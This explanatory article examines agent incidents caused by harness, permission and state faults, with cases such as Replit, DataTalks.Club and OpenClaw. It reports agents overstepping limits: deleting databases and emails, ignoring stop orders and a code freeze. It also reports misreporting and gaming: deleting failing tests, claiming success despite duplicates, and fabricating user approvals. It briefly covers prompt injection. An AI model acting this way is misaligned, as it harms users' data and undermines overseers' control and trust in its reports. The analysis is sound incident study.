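# Benign Misconfiguration as a Source of AI Agent Incidents

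## What counts as a benign misconfiguration

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands or payments, and carries them out through tools. Agents sometimes delete data, spend money or enter systems they should not touch, and in most publicly reported cases nobody had attacked them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 72 real-world incidents in which an agent did harm and found no attacker in 62. Some of this harm happens because somebody set up the software around the model incorrectly, a fault known as a benign misconfiguration. "Benign" means that the people who introduced the fault intended no harm, though the damage can be severe.

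Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to fix the search page. The agent edits the code and then runs the shop's test suite to check the fix, as most programmers would. The suite starts by emptying the customer table and filling it with made-up customers, which it is supposed to do in a scratch database. But months earlier, a colleague pasted the live database's address into the tests' settings file, so the test run deletes the shop's real customer records.

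Five things played a part in this. The model picked the command, but a model only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools, stores its state and controls when it runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives nearly the same definition and treats "scaffold" as a synonym. Because people use both words loosely, Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to define them precisely. The tools are the actions available to the model, here a shell that runs commands. The permissions set what those tools may do, and in the shop they included erasing tables in the live database. The environment is whatever the tools act on, here the code, the settings file and both databases. "Setup" means everything on this list except the model.

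A benign misconfiguration can cause an accident without an AI. GitHub's *Today's Outage* describes one from November 2010, when an engineer at the code-hosting company was upgrading its automated test system and a configuration error pointed that system at the production environment. Every test run started by destroying and re-creating the database, so the system destroyed the production database. When an agent is involved, a model chooses the last step before the damage, which makes it much harder to tell whether the model or the setup was at fault.

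### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens between a request and a reply in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in broadly the same way. A setup fault can enter at any step in this process except the third.

1. Something triggers the agent. In the shop it was a developer's message, but it can also be a timer or an event in another program. A fault here may start the agent twice, or at the wrong moment, or when nobody is around to answer a question. *CONTRA (2026)*, a study of agents that users can configure for themselves, found harmful actions more likely when a "heartbeat" (a recurring wake-up signal) started the agent than when a user did. In heartbeat mode the agents were generally reluctant to ask for confirmation.

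2. The harness assembles the input. It combines the request with standing instructions, a list of tools, and notes on the working folder and on what the agent may touch. Each message carries a role label, which tells the model where the text comes from and how much weight it should have. In Codex the order of priority runs from system through developer and user down to assistant, the label for the model's own earlier messages. The harness might attach the wrong label, or describe permissions that differ from the real ones.

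3. The model chooses. It either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, here the command that runs the tests. A poor choice at this point is the model's own, although the earlier steps determined what information it had.

4. The harness carries out the tool call. The same command is harmless against a scratch database and ruinous against the live one, and this is where the shop's fault came in. Codex has another opening for faults at this step. Its sandbox, a barrier around the files and networks that a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, and an operator who assumes otherwise is running a different setup from the one they have in mind.

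5. The harness stores the result. It appends the tool's output to the input and queries the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A fault in this step could drop an instruction that still mattered, or carry text from one user's session into another's, which is a form of state leakage.

The wrong address sat in the shop's settings file for months without causing an error. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls such a fault dormant until it causes an error, at which point it becomes active. The person who introduced a fault may therefore have left the company by the time an agent runs into it.

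### Attacks, bad judgement and unwise designs

The shop could also lose its records if an outsider filed a bug report containing a hidden instruction for any agent reading it to wipe the customer table. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It can work because the model receives the outsider's text and the developer's request in the same input and may follow either. The loss would be the same as before, but in this case someone intended it.

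*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies harm by the intent of the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent. Harm from prompt injection against an honest operator's agent therefore counts as unintentional, as does harm from misconfigured tools. This classification suits the paper's purpose of tracing an agent back to its owner, but it is unsuitable for finding setup faults because it groups sabotage with mistakes such as typing errors.

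Many well-known prompt injections never hurt anyone. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's data. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, classify this case, known as EchoLeak, as a demonstrated capability because no source documents harm to a customer. They reserve "realized harm" for events in which a real party suffered a consequence. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with machine-generated reasoning, uses the term more loosely. It describes a misconfigured Meta model that tried to break into another company's system, and calls this a "realized harm scenario" while stating that no actual damage occurred. The stricter definition is better for counting incidents, because the looser one counts a near miss the same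 as a lost database.

A no-attacker incident is any agent incident in which nobody tried to make the agent do harm. Such an incident can happen in a sound setup, so ruling out an attacker does not establish a misconfiguration. For example, the shop's tests might run in the scratch database as they should, three might fail, and the model might delete those three and report that everything passes, although nothing in the setup needs correcting. Wang and colleagues label such behaviour "goal overreach", which covers tampering with tests and leaving the task's scope, and they found it in 10 of their 72 incidents. They labelled another 7 "instruction disregard", meaning that the agent broke an explicit rule. Neither label by itself implies a faulty setup. Their most common label, "wrong target" (23 incidents), is ambiguous, since an agent can hit the wrong database because the model mixed up two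 names or because a settings file held the wrong one.

Other setups do harm even though they work exactly as their owners wanted. If the shop's owner tells the agent to email every lapsed customer each morning until they buy something, and it does, thousands of people have grounds for complaint. The policy is bad, but a human assistant with a mailing list would have carried it out the same way.

### A narrow and a wide definition

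How broadly the term should apply depends on the standard the setup has to meet. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system fails either because it departs from its specification or because the specification was inadequate. The two definitions follow that distinction.

Under the narrow definition, a benign misconfiguration occurs when the actual harness, permissions or environment differ from what the operator intended, nobody introduced the difference with hostile intent, and it contributed to a harmful action. The shop's settings file meets this definition. *AI Safety (2026)* describes other examples, cybersecurity evaluations in which agents were told they had no internet access although a configuration error had left their machines online.

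The wide definition also covers missing safeguards. It includes setups that match the operator's intention but let the agent delete data without confirmation, make payments without a limit, or run tests with credentials that give access to live systems. It applies whether the operator overlooked the safeguard or left it out on purpose, partly because public accounts seldom reveal which. It therefore includes some intended but unwise designs. Neither definition covers the daily emails, because the problem there is the goal itself.

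The wide definition needs a limit, because some conceivable safeguard would have prevented almost any accident. A workable limit comes from Wang and colleagues' label "unchecked authority", which covers high-impact actions taken "without the confirmation, limit or scoping a human process would require". They applied it to 21 of the 72 incidents. The label still leaves room for argument, since a bank and a five-person shop require different checks on their staff. The narrow definition is precise, but it depends on knowing what somebody intended, and operators do not always record that beforehand.

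The term has long been ambiguous in computer security too. One definition of *misconfiguration* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers a setting that "violates a configuration policy" and also one that "permits or causes unintended behavior". The first part is close to the narrow definition, and the second is broader. NIST's wording concerns settings, but a benign misconfiguration of an agent can also be a bug in the harness's code. Either can mislabel a message, and the difference matters little to the operator who receives it.

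### Three questions in order

The following rule sorts an incident under either definition.

1. Was there an attacker? If so, the incident is an attack, and the sorting stops.
2. Did the setup match its operator's intention? If it did not, the incident is a candidate for the narrow definition. If it did, but an ordinary safeguard was missing, it is a candidate for the wide one only. If neither applies, look to the model's judgement or the design.
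3. Would a correct setup have prevented the harm? "Correct" means the setup that the operator intended or, under the wide definition, the same setup with the missing safeguard added. A yes confirms the candidate. A no means that the fault was present but did not produce this harm.

An outside attack usually needs some weakness inside the system to work, so a rule that checked the setup first would classify many attacks as misconfigurations.

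In the shop incident, nobody attacked the agent. The developers meant the tests to use a scratch database, but the tests used the live one. If the settings file had held the right address, the same command would have erased only made-up customers. The incident meets the narrow definition of a benign misconfiguration, and therefore the wide one too.

One sentence in a project document can change which definition an incident meets. Wang and colleagues built an offline test much like the shop, modelled on the July 2025 incident in which the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. In their version, a project document states that previews, tests and the live site share one database. If the team chose that arrangement, the setup matched its operator's intention, and it meets only the wide definition, because nothing separates testing from live data.

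The same experiment answers the third question empirically. Wang and colleagues ran current models on this version and on a control that differed only in giving the tests a temporary database. The models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The shared database was therefore necessary for the harm in this test, but not sufficient. The other half of the sessions ended without loss, and when the researchers ran the test in two shipped products, Codex and Claude Code, the models asked for permission and deleted nothing. A yes to the third question means that the incident is attributed to the setup, but the model may still be at fault, because a more careful one might have read the document and stopped.

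### Why the label matters

Whether an incident counts as a benign misconfiguration first affects who has to fix it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors such as training, system prompts and scaffolding, contextual factors such as tools and excessive access, and cognitive errors, where the agent overlooks or misreads something. They accept that the first two overlap, and advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy. Setup faults appear in both, so a reader of such an analysis has to look at the specific cause as well as its category. After its 2010 accident, GitHub planned to make its production machines unreachable from the machine that runs the tests. An operator can make that change, but a model developer can't make it for them. If a model deletes failing tests in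 a sound setup, the developer has most of the work to do.

The label also affects testing. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A team that blames the shop's loss on careless judgement will probably test the next model in a clean environment, see it pass, and deploy it with the same settings file.

The choice of term can also affect who is blamed and who pays. A vendor has reason to prefer "misconfiguration", which tends to point at the customer, while a customer has reason to say that the AI went rogue, and real cases have produced such disputes. First reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues came across a headline about an AI agent that had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Definitions can affect contracts too. NIST normally counts configuration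 problems as vulnerabilities, but for one of its product validation programmes, and for the purchasing terms that depend on it, "vulnerability" means only software flaws.

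## Faults in what the agent is told: triggers, role labels and stored state

A language model gets all its information about the current job from its input. If the harness sends the same job twice, attributes a message to the wrong speaker or drops an instruction, a careful model can still take a harmful step, even when every tool works and every permission is right. These faults enter the loop described above when something triggers the agent, when the harness assembles the input and when it stores the result.

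### Triggers and repeated runs

A timer, a webhook (an automatic message from one program to another) or a retry after an error can start an agent more often than its owner intended.

Whether this does harm depends on the job. Programmers call an action idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Setting a product's price to $20 is idempotent, but charging a customer $20 normally isn't, because a second charge brings the total to $40.

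Suppose the small online shop lets an agent charge its subscribers each night. In this invented log for one $20 invoice, the scheduler restarts after the first run and starts the job again because it has no record that the job finished.

| Time | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The timer starts run A, which finds invoice 1042 unpaid. | The timer starts run A, which finds invoice 1042 unpaid. |
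| 02:01 | Run A charges $20 and attaches the key "invoice-1042". | Run A charges $20 without a key. |
| 02:02 | The scheduler restarts and starts run B. The shop's records still show the invoice as unpaid. | The scheduler restarts and starts run B. The shop's records still show the invoice as unpaid. |
| 02:03 | Run B sends the charge with the same key, and the payment service returns the first receipt. | Run B charges another $20. |

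The key in the correct version is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The payment service carries out only one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result. Run B acted sensibly in both versions, given the information available to it.

Ordinary software has the same problem. LaunchNotes, a software company, reported that a scheduled job hit an error while sending a batch of emails and then retried the whole batch, including emails to people who had already received theirs. For email agents, Nylas' *Prevent duplicate and conflicting agent replies* lists repeated webhooks and races between workers among the usual causes of double replies. A scheduler bug in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can act on its user's email, messages and files, meant that a restart could resend a scheduled message after a brief sending failure. OpenClaw's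 *fix(cron): prevent duplicate proactive delivery on transient retry* fixed this by taking such messages out of the queue for resending. Clock changes can also cause repeats, because 1:30 a.m. happens twice when the clocks go back in autumn. OpenClaw's release notes now specify that a job set for a repeated time runs at the first one. The resending bug departed from what the developers intended, as the narrow definition requires, but the record of the fix mentions no harm.

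One first-hand account, Patrick's *I Accidentally Spammed My Only Customer 12 Times in 90 Minutes*, does describe harm. The narrator is an AI agent that runs a subscription business, and a timer starts a new session for it about every 30 minutes. A login fault was locking out the only paying customer, so one session emailed him an explanation and a fix. The sessions shared a file that recorded the login problem but not the email, so each new session found the same problem and sent the same message. After 12 messages, the customer told the agent to stop.

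The harm was small but real. The setup worked as its builder had planned but lacked a check on what it had already sent, so the case fits only the wide definition. However, the figures are inconsistent. A timer with a 30-minute interval fires at most four times in 90 minutes, and 12 emails would take a run about every eight minutes. If the timer did fire that often, the business also had a misconfiguration in the narrow sense.

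Other accounts give too little detail to classify. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that after the software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Either a trigger that fired repeatedly or a model that misread its task could have caused this.

### Why checking first is not enough

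One remedy is to check whether an action has already happened before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper, a layer of code around the tools, that does this. When the task was to activate a customer, an agent that retried without checking duplicated the action in 20%, 44% and 72% of runs at low, medium and high fault levels. With the wrapper, the rates were 0%, 16% and 20%.

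Some duplicates occur even when the agent checks first, because it can check too early. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine recent models through almost 26,000 episodes with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A ledger hidden from the agents recorded every effect, so the grading didn't rely on their reports. When a request had gone through but the confirmation was lost, the six frontier models duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing, sent it again and caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a single request twice, the rate was 74%. No error message appears in that case, so the agent has no reason to check.

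Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests. Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀. In one world the service never carries it out, and in another it does so after a delay *δ*. An agent that always gets the job done within a time *T* in the first world must resend the request by *t*₀ + *T*. Let *λ* be the time a new record takes to show up in a search. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the agent sees the same things in both worlds until it resends the request. It therefore resends the request in the second world too, and the customer pays twice.

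Waiting helps if the operator knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes right. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait left duplicates in 16% of episodes. Idempotency keys worked better and added no wait. Once every service accepted them, agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

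In Li's tests, swapping one shipped harness for another made almost no difference, but a common setting that makes client software silently retry failed requests cut the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. So a double charge may come from a retry setting or from a payment tool without keys, even though the log shows the model sending the request. The agent's own report can't be relied on to reveal the problem, because in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

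The experiment is a limited guide to scheduler faults. Nearly all the tasks told the agent to do everything exactly once, and weaker models did worse without that instruction. Each episode also had only one agent, which could remember its first attempt. When a scheduler starts two separate runs, the second doesn't remember the first, so a key protects the customer only if both runs use the same one, such as an invoice number, rather than each generating a random key.

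### Waking with nobody there

A wake-up signal can also do harm when it fires on schedule. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its heartbeat normally starts the agent every 30 minutes in the user's main session, and the standard prompt tells the agent to read a checklist and "follow it strictly". By default, the harness doesn't deliver the agent's reply to any outside channel, so if the agent asks about an unclear item, nobody is there to read the question.

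Suppose the shop's checklist includes "clear out old orders". During the day, the agent could ask the owner whether "old" means a month or five years, and whether "clear out" means archive or delete. At three in the morning, with nobody available to answer, it can either skip the item or guess. An instruction to follow the list strictly makes guessing more likely, which is consistent with *CONTRA*'s finding that agents acted harmfully more often when a heartbeat woke them. The operator can reduce the risk by requiring the agent to wait for a reply before doing anything irreversible. Without such a rule, the setup still works as documented, so only the wide definition applies.

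### How a conversation becomes one labelled text

OpenClaw's harness sends the heartbeat prompt word for word as the user message, although no user has written anything.

Before the harness calls the model, software joins the labelled messages into one text, each starting with a marker that shows its role. The model reads this text and continues it piece by piece until it produces a marker that ends its turn. The owner's order, a web page and the model's own earlier words all arrive in the same text, and the markers are the only formal difference between them.

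The user label can cover text that no person typed. In one Claude Code history, sg4tech found that 86.7% of the entries with the user role were not plausibly typed by a human. They were tool results or templates that the harness had inserted. Anthropic's programming interface places tool results inside user messages by design, so finding such text under a "user" label in a log does not prove a fault. The model and the software that checks permissions do, however, need to be able to tell a person's words from everything else under that label.

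According to issue #44778 in the bug tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, timers and task notices reach the model labelled as user messages. Suppose the agent asks the user whether to deploy the shop's new search page, and then a notice arrives that a background task has finished. If the notice is labelled as a user message, the model may mistake it for the user's approval.

Anthropic has fixed a closely related fault in Claude Code. According to the release notes, the software had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks as keyboard input. In auto mode, which asks the user for permission less often, such a message could approve a pending action. This could happen without the model being confused, because the software itself treated the message as the user's consent. The behaviour was plainly unintended, so any harm from it would meet the narrow definition, but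 the notes don't mention any.

OpenClaw also had a labelling fault that was benign in origin. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) explains that the output of some webhook-triggered runs could enter the main session as a trusted system event when it should have been marked "untrusted". The advisory rates the severity as low, because an attacker could have used the wrong label to strengthen a prompt injection but not to bypass the agent's tool restrictions or sandbox.

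Labels can also go wrong after they leave the harness, because requests often pass through other programs before reaching the model. When newer versions of Claude Code began to put system-labelled entries in the message list, vLLM, a program for running models, rejected the requests with an error, and Syraxius proposed a fix. The problem with how LiteLLM, which passes requests on to model providers, handled such entries was harder to notice. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) report that a change to LiteLLM in July 2026 stopped the reuse of already processed text for some Claude Code users. The answers stayed correct, but daily spending rose two- to threefold for the teams that complained. This unintended fault caused a financial loss, but it was not an agent incident because no agent chose a harmful action.

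### When the model approves its own request

The best-known cases of agents confusing who said what come from the programmer Gareth Dwyer. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), Dwyer describes asking the agent to preview an article and name its five worst typos. The agent named them, then wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer challenged it, the agent insisted that Dwyer had written the message. In another session, it asked whether to continue a search for flights and answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!"

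In April 2026, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, it asked whether to commit its progress, meaning save the changes to the project's history, and treated its own question as approval. Dwyer's own cases did no lasting damage, because the typos were easy to correct. Dwyer had been running agents with permission prompts switched off, so nothing would stop a mistaken approval from taking effect. That missing safeguard brings the typo case under the wide definition, if publishing an unfinished article counts as harm. Whether the case meets the narrow definition depends on what went wrong.

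Dwyer blamed a harness fault in which the software labels some of the model's internal messages as the user's. That would explain the agent's confidence, and the fixes described above show that such faults do occur. The labels may instead have been right, and the model may have misidentified who had spoken. Models are trained on large amounts of written dialogue and can produce either side of it, so a model that has just written a question may go on to write the likely answer.

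After the April article spread, Dwyer added that readers had seen the same behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, and that it seemed to happen more in very long conversations. A user of Cursor, a different coding tool, described it with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. Reports from several harnesses make it less likely that a bug in one of them caused every case, but harness bugs could still explain some. In *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, a reply on Cursor's forum confirmed that an internal task notice had been put in a user's input box by mistake. The pattern with long conversations fits either a model or a harness fault, because a model is likely to lose track in a long conversation and a harness starts to shorten the history.

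In a post on the forum LessWrong, Young describes Claude Code monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, it sometimes sent itself a message that began with "Human:" and told it to change how it was monitoring, which it then did. The label appeared as ordinary text, which suggests that the model wrote the message. One commenter worried that a model could learn to invent a user who lets it skip a test, and so cheat while appearing to obey. That would be a failure of the model's judgement, whether or not the setup was faulty.

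Both explanations can be true at once. Another commenter on Young's post supplied a log in which Claude asked whether to commit its work, a notice arrived that a background task had finished, and the next line was "Yes, please commit," which the user hadn't typed. The notice may have prompted the model to invent the approval. Anthropic has since changed the harness to add an explicit statement to these notices that no human input has occurred, so that the agent doesn't act on fabricated approvals. This fix changes the model's input to compensate for a weakness in the model.

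In the following invented log, the owner has told the agent to ask before it deploys anything. The three versions contain the same messages and differ only in the label or in how the model reads it.

| Message in the log | Correct version | Harness fault | Confused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's request for a new search page | User | User | User |
| The model's question whether to deploy it | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
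| The harness's notice that a task has finished | Task notice | User | Task notice |
| The model's own words "Yes, please deploy" | Assistant | User | Assistant |
| What the agent does next | Waits for the owner | Deploys | Deploys |

A screenshot cannot show which of these happened, because the interface may display a message differently from how the model received it.

1. Find where the approval came from. If the words appear in the model's raw output, the model wrote them. If they don't, the investigator has to look for another program or a stray keystroke.
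2. Read the next request exactly as the model received it, after every program in between has handled it. If the words are there under the user's label, the software mislabelled them. If they carry the assistant's label and the model still attributes them to the user, the model is confused.
3. Check what the permission software counted as approval. It may have accepted a timer or a notice without involving the model at all.

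The agent's own account is weak evidence here, as Dwyer's exchange shows. The saved history can also mislead, partly because the user label is applied broadly and partly because an agent may be able to edit the file. Anthropic has added a rule to auto mode that blocks tampering with session transcripts, but keeping a copy that the agent can't access would be even safer. The cause of Dwyer's cases remains unresolved because no public account of them includes the exact requests sent to the model.

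### Lost, stale and leaked state

An agent that works for hours or days depends on what the harness has stored. That information can be missing, be out of date, or come from somewhere it shouldn't. The following table shows an invented example of each for the shop.

| Kind of fault | Correct entry in the log | Faulty entry in the log | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Summary of earlier work: "Suggest refunds, but issue none. 40 requests read." | "Handle refunds. 40 requests read." | Issues the refunds |
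| Stale | Today's server list: "Server 2 is live." | Last spring's server list: "Server 2 is for testing." | Erases server 2 |
| Leaked | This shop's customer list | This shop's list and another shop's | Emails the other shop's customers |

The best-known case of an agent losing an instruction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had connected OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces messages in which Yue orders it to stop three times in three minutes while it keeps running commands, one of them with the comment "Nuclear option". Yue finally had to run to the computer that hosted it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

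Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness shortens a long history. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the instruction got lost as a result. The test could not have revealed this fault because its history never grew long enough to be compacted.

Compaction is a plausible but incomplete explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told another user she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she found in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored orders to stop that arrived after it had started deleting. Those orders may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or the model may have read them and carried on. The full log of the model's inputs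 would show which happened.

If the deletions went through as TechBriefly reports, this was realized harm, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The case is a strong candidate for the narrow definition, because Yue wanted a restriction in force and the harness apparently dropped it. Confirming this would require showing that the agent would have held back if the instruction had still been in place. The case fits the wide definition more securely, because the only safeguard against deletion was a sentence in the conversation, and a permission that let the agent read emails but not delete them would have survived compaction.

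Another loss of state was much better documented and did less damage. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the history so that the model can later see why it made each edit. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to save money and time when users returned to old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the older reasoning once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

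The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. Idle sessions are common for some users. Willison, commenting on the postmortem, had 11 open and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones.

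Anthropic describes degraded service and mentions no harmful action. The harness clearly didn't work as its makers intended, but a fault counts as a benign misconfiguration only if it contributes to harm, so this one doesn't qualify. It might have qualified if the missing reasoning had included, for example, the discovery that a database was live. The same postmortem covers two other changes that made Claude Code worse, a lower default for how long the model thinks and an instruction to write shorter answers. Both worked as designed but were poor choices, so the narrow definition would exclude them even if they had done harm.

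Removing old reasoning is often normal. Young quotes documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI that describes some models losing their earlier reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. An investigator who finds reasoning missing from a log therefore has to check what that version of the product was meant to keep.

In the DataTalks.Club case, the agent first had too little information and then the wrong file. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site and its data engineering courses, described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. He managed the site's servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file, its record of what it has built. Grigorev thought this file was stored online, but it was on an old computer.

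On February 26, 2026, Grigorev had Claude Code run Terraform on a new computer to add another website to existing infrastructure. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of that infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file over and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, then chose Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to finish the job. Because the old file listed the real site instead of the duplicates, the command deleted the database, with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it 24 hours later.

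Although the data was recovered, the site was down for a day, and Grigorev now pays about 10% more for cloud services. Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. This is partly right. Grigorev did not intend the file to be missing, and if it had been online, there would have been no duplicates to clean up, so the case meets the narrow definition. But the model also made a dangerous choice when it swapped the files and ran a command that destroys everything on the list. Grigorev saw the command coming and let it run, and had earlier overruled Claude's advice to keep the two sites separate because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The database also had no protection against deletion. Anthropic's release notes now say that auto mode blocks "terraform destroy" unless the user asked for that specific set of infrastructure.

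State can also leak between tasks that should be separate. An OpenClaw heartbeat shares the main session by default, so whatever the agent reads in the background can affect its later work. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested this on an older version of OpenClaw and found that misinformation from a simulated social network could enter the agent's memory and influence what it did in later sessions, without any hidden instruction. Settings can leak too. OpenClaw's documentation warns of "heartbeat model bleed", in which a heartbeat switches the session to a smaller model that is still in use for the user's next request. Since sharing the session is the documented default, harm from such misinformation would meet only the wide definition. The experiments exposed no real users to it.

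Leaks between customers are more serious, because the information belongs to somebody else. On May 1, 2025, the project-management software company Asana launched a connector that let AI applications read and use its customers' data. On June 4 it found a bug in the connector. Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the connector (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). Exposure was limited to the kinds of projects and tasks that the user had permission to see. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, and no outside hack was involved. Lyons reports in The Register that the connector was offline from June 5 to June 17 and that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error.

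TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says that the platform "was leaking data for a month", which goes further than Asana's wording. Asana's notice establishes that customers' data was open to strangers, but not that any stranger saw it, so by the strict standard the harm is potential rather than realized. The fault is easier to classify, since no company intends to show one customer's projects to another. If an assistant did pass on another company's plans, the case would meet the narrow definition. The model would have had little chance of preventing it, because it would have sent an ordinary query through an approved tool and received data that looked like its own user's.

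## Faults in what the agent can reach: credentials, environments and networks

An agent with complete and accurate input can still do harm if its tools reach further than anyone realises. Its reach is everything its tool calls can affect, including files, databases, accounts and other computers. The operator and the model each estimate that reach, the model from the prompt and from what it finds while working. If both underestimate it, neither has a reason to question an ordinary command.

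Much of an agent's reach comes from credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that a program presents to show it has permission. A service that receives a valid token usually has no way to check who is using it or why. An agent that finds a token in a file can therefore do everything the token permits, whatever it was created for.

The following invented examples show how four such faults could affect the small online shop.

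| Fault | What the owner believes | What is true | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production credentials in a development workspace | The workspace holds only the key to a practice payment account. | It also holds the key to the real account. | Tries out the refund button 50 times | 50 real refunds |
| Shared database | The preview site has its own copy of the orders. | The preview and the live site use the same orders. | Clears the orders to load samples | Real orders disappear |
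| Over-broad token | The token can only change the shop's web address. | It can also delete servers. | Deletes a server that looks unused | The shop goes offline |
| Unintended network path | The test machine can't send anything out. | It can send email. | Sends a trial newsletter | 3,000 customers receive it |

All four actions would be harmless in the setup that the owner has in mind.

### A database shared with the live site

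In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from users' descriptions. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

Replit apps at that time used a single database for both development and the live site, a possibility SaaStr's team had never considered. Any change the agent tried during development could therefore affect the real records.

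Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change. The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, with no technical lock behind them. Fortune (2025) describes it as a protective measure, but SaaStr writes that Replit's design made a real freeze impossible to enforce.

The sequence of the deletion is less certain than most retellings suggest. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked" and ran the command "npm run db:push" without permission. Developers often use a command of that name to make a database's structure match the code, which is routine during development but can destroy data. But the agent had also told Lemkin that the database already appeared empty. Either something else had cleared it earlier, or the queries came back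 empty for some other reason and the command may have destroyed records that were still there. SaaStr gives the second version. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* follows Lemkin's posts day by day, but it too relies on what the agent admitted about the deletion.

The agent that made those admissions also misreported the outcome. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks. The missing documentation could explain why the agent was wrong, but not why it stated a guess as a fact.

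The faults occurred in this order:

1. Replit gave the app one database for development and live use. This is the earliest point at which a correct setup would have prevented the harm, because with separate databases the agent would have damaged only development data.
2. SaaStr assumed that the databases were separate and kept real records in the one that the agent was working on.
3. The freeze existed only as text, so no software blocked the agent's command.
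4. The agent ran the command without asking, despite repeated instructions. This was the model's error.
5. The agent lacked the recovery documentation and told Lemkin that the data was gone for good, which SaaStr says nearly prevented the recovery.

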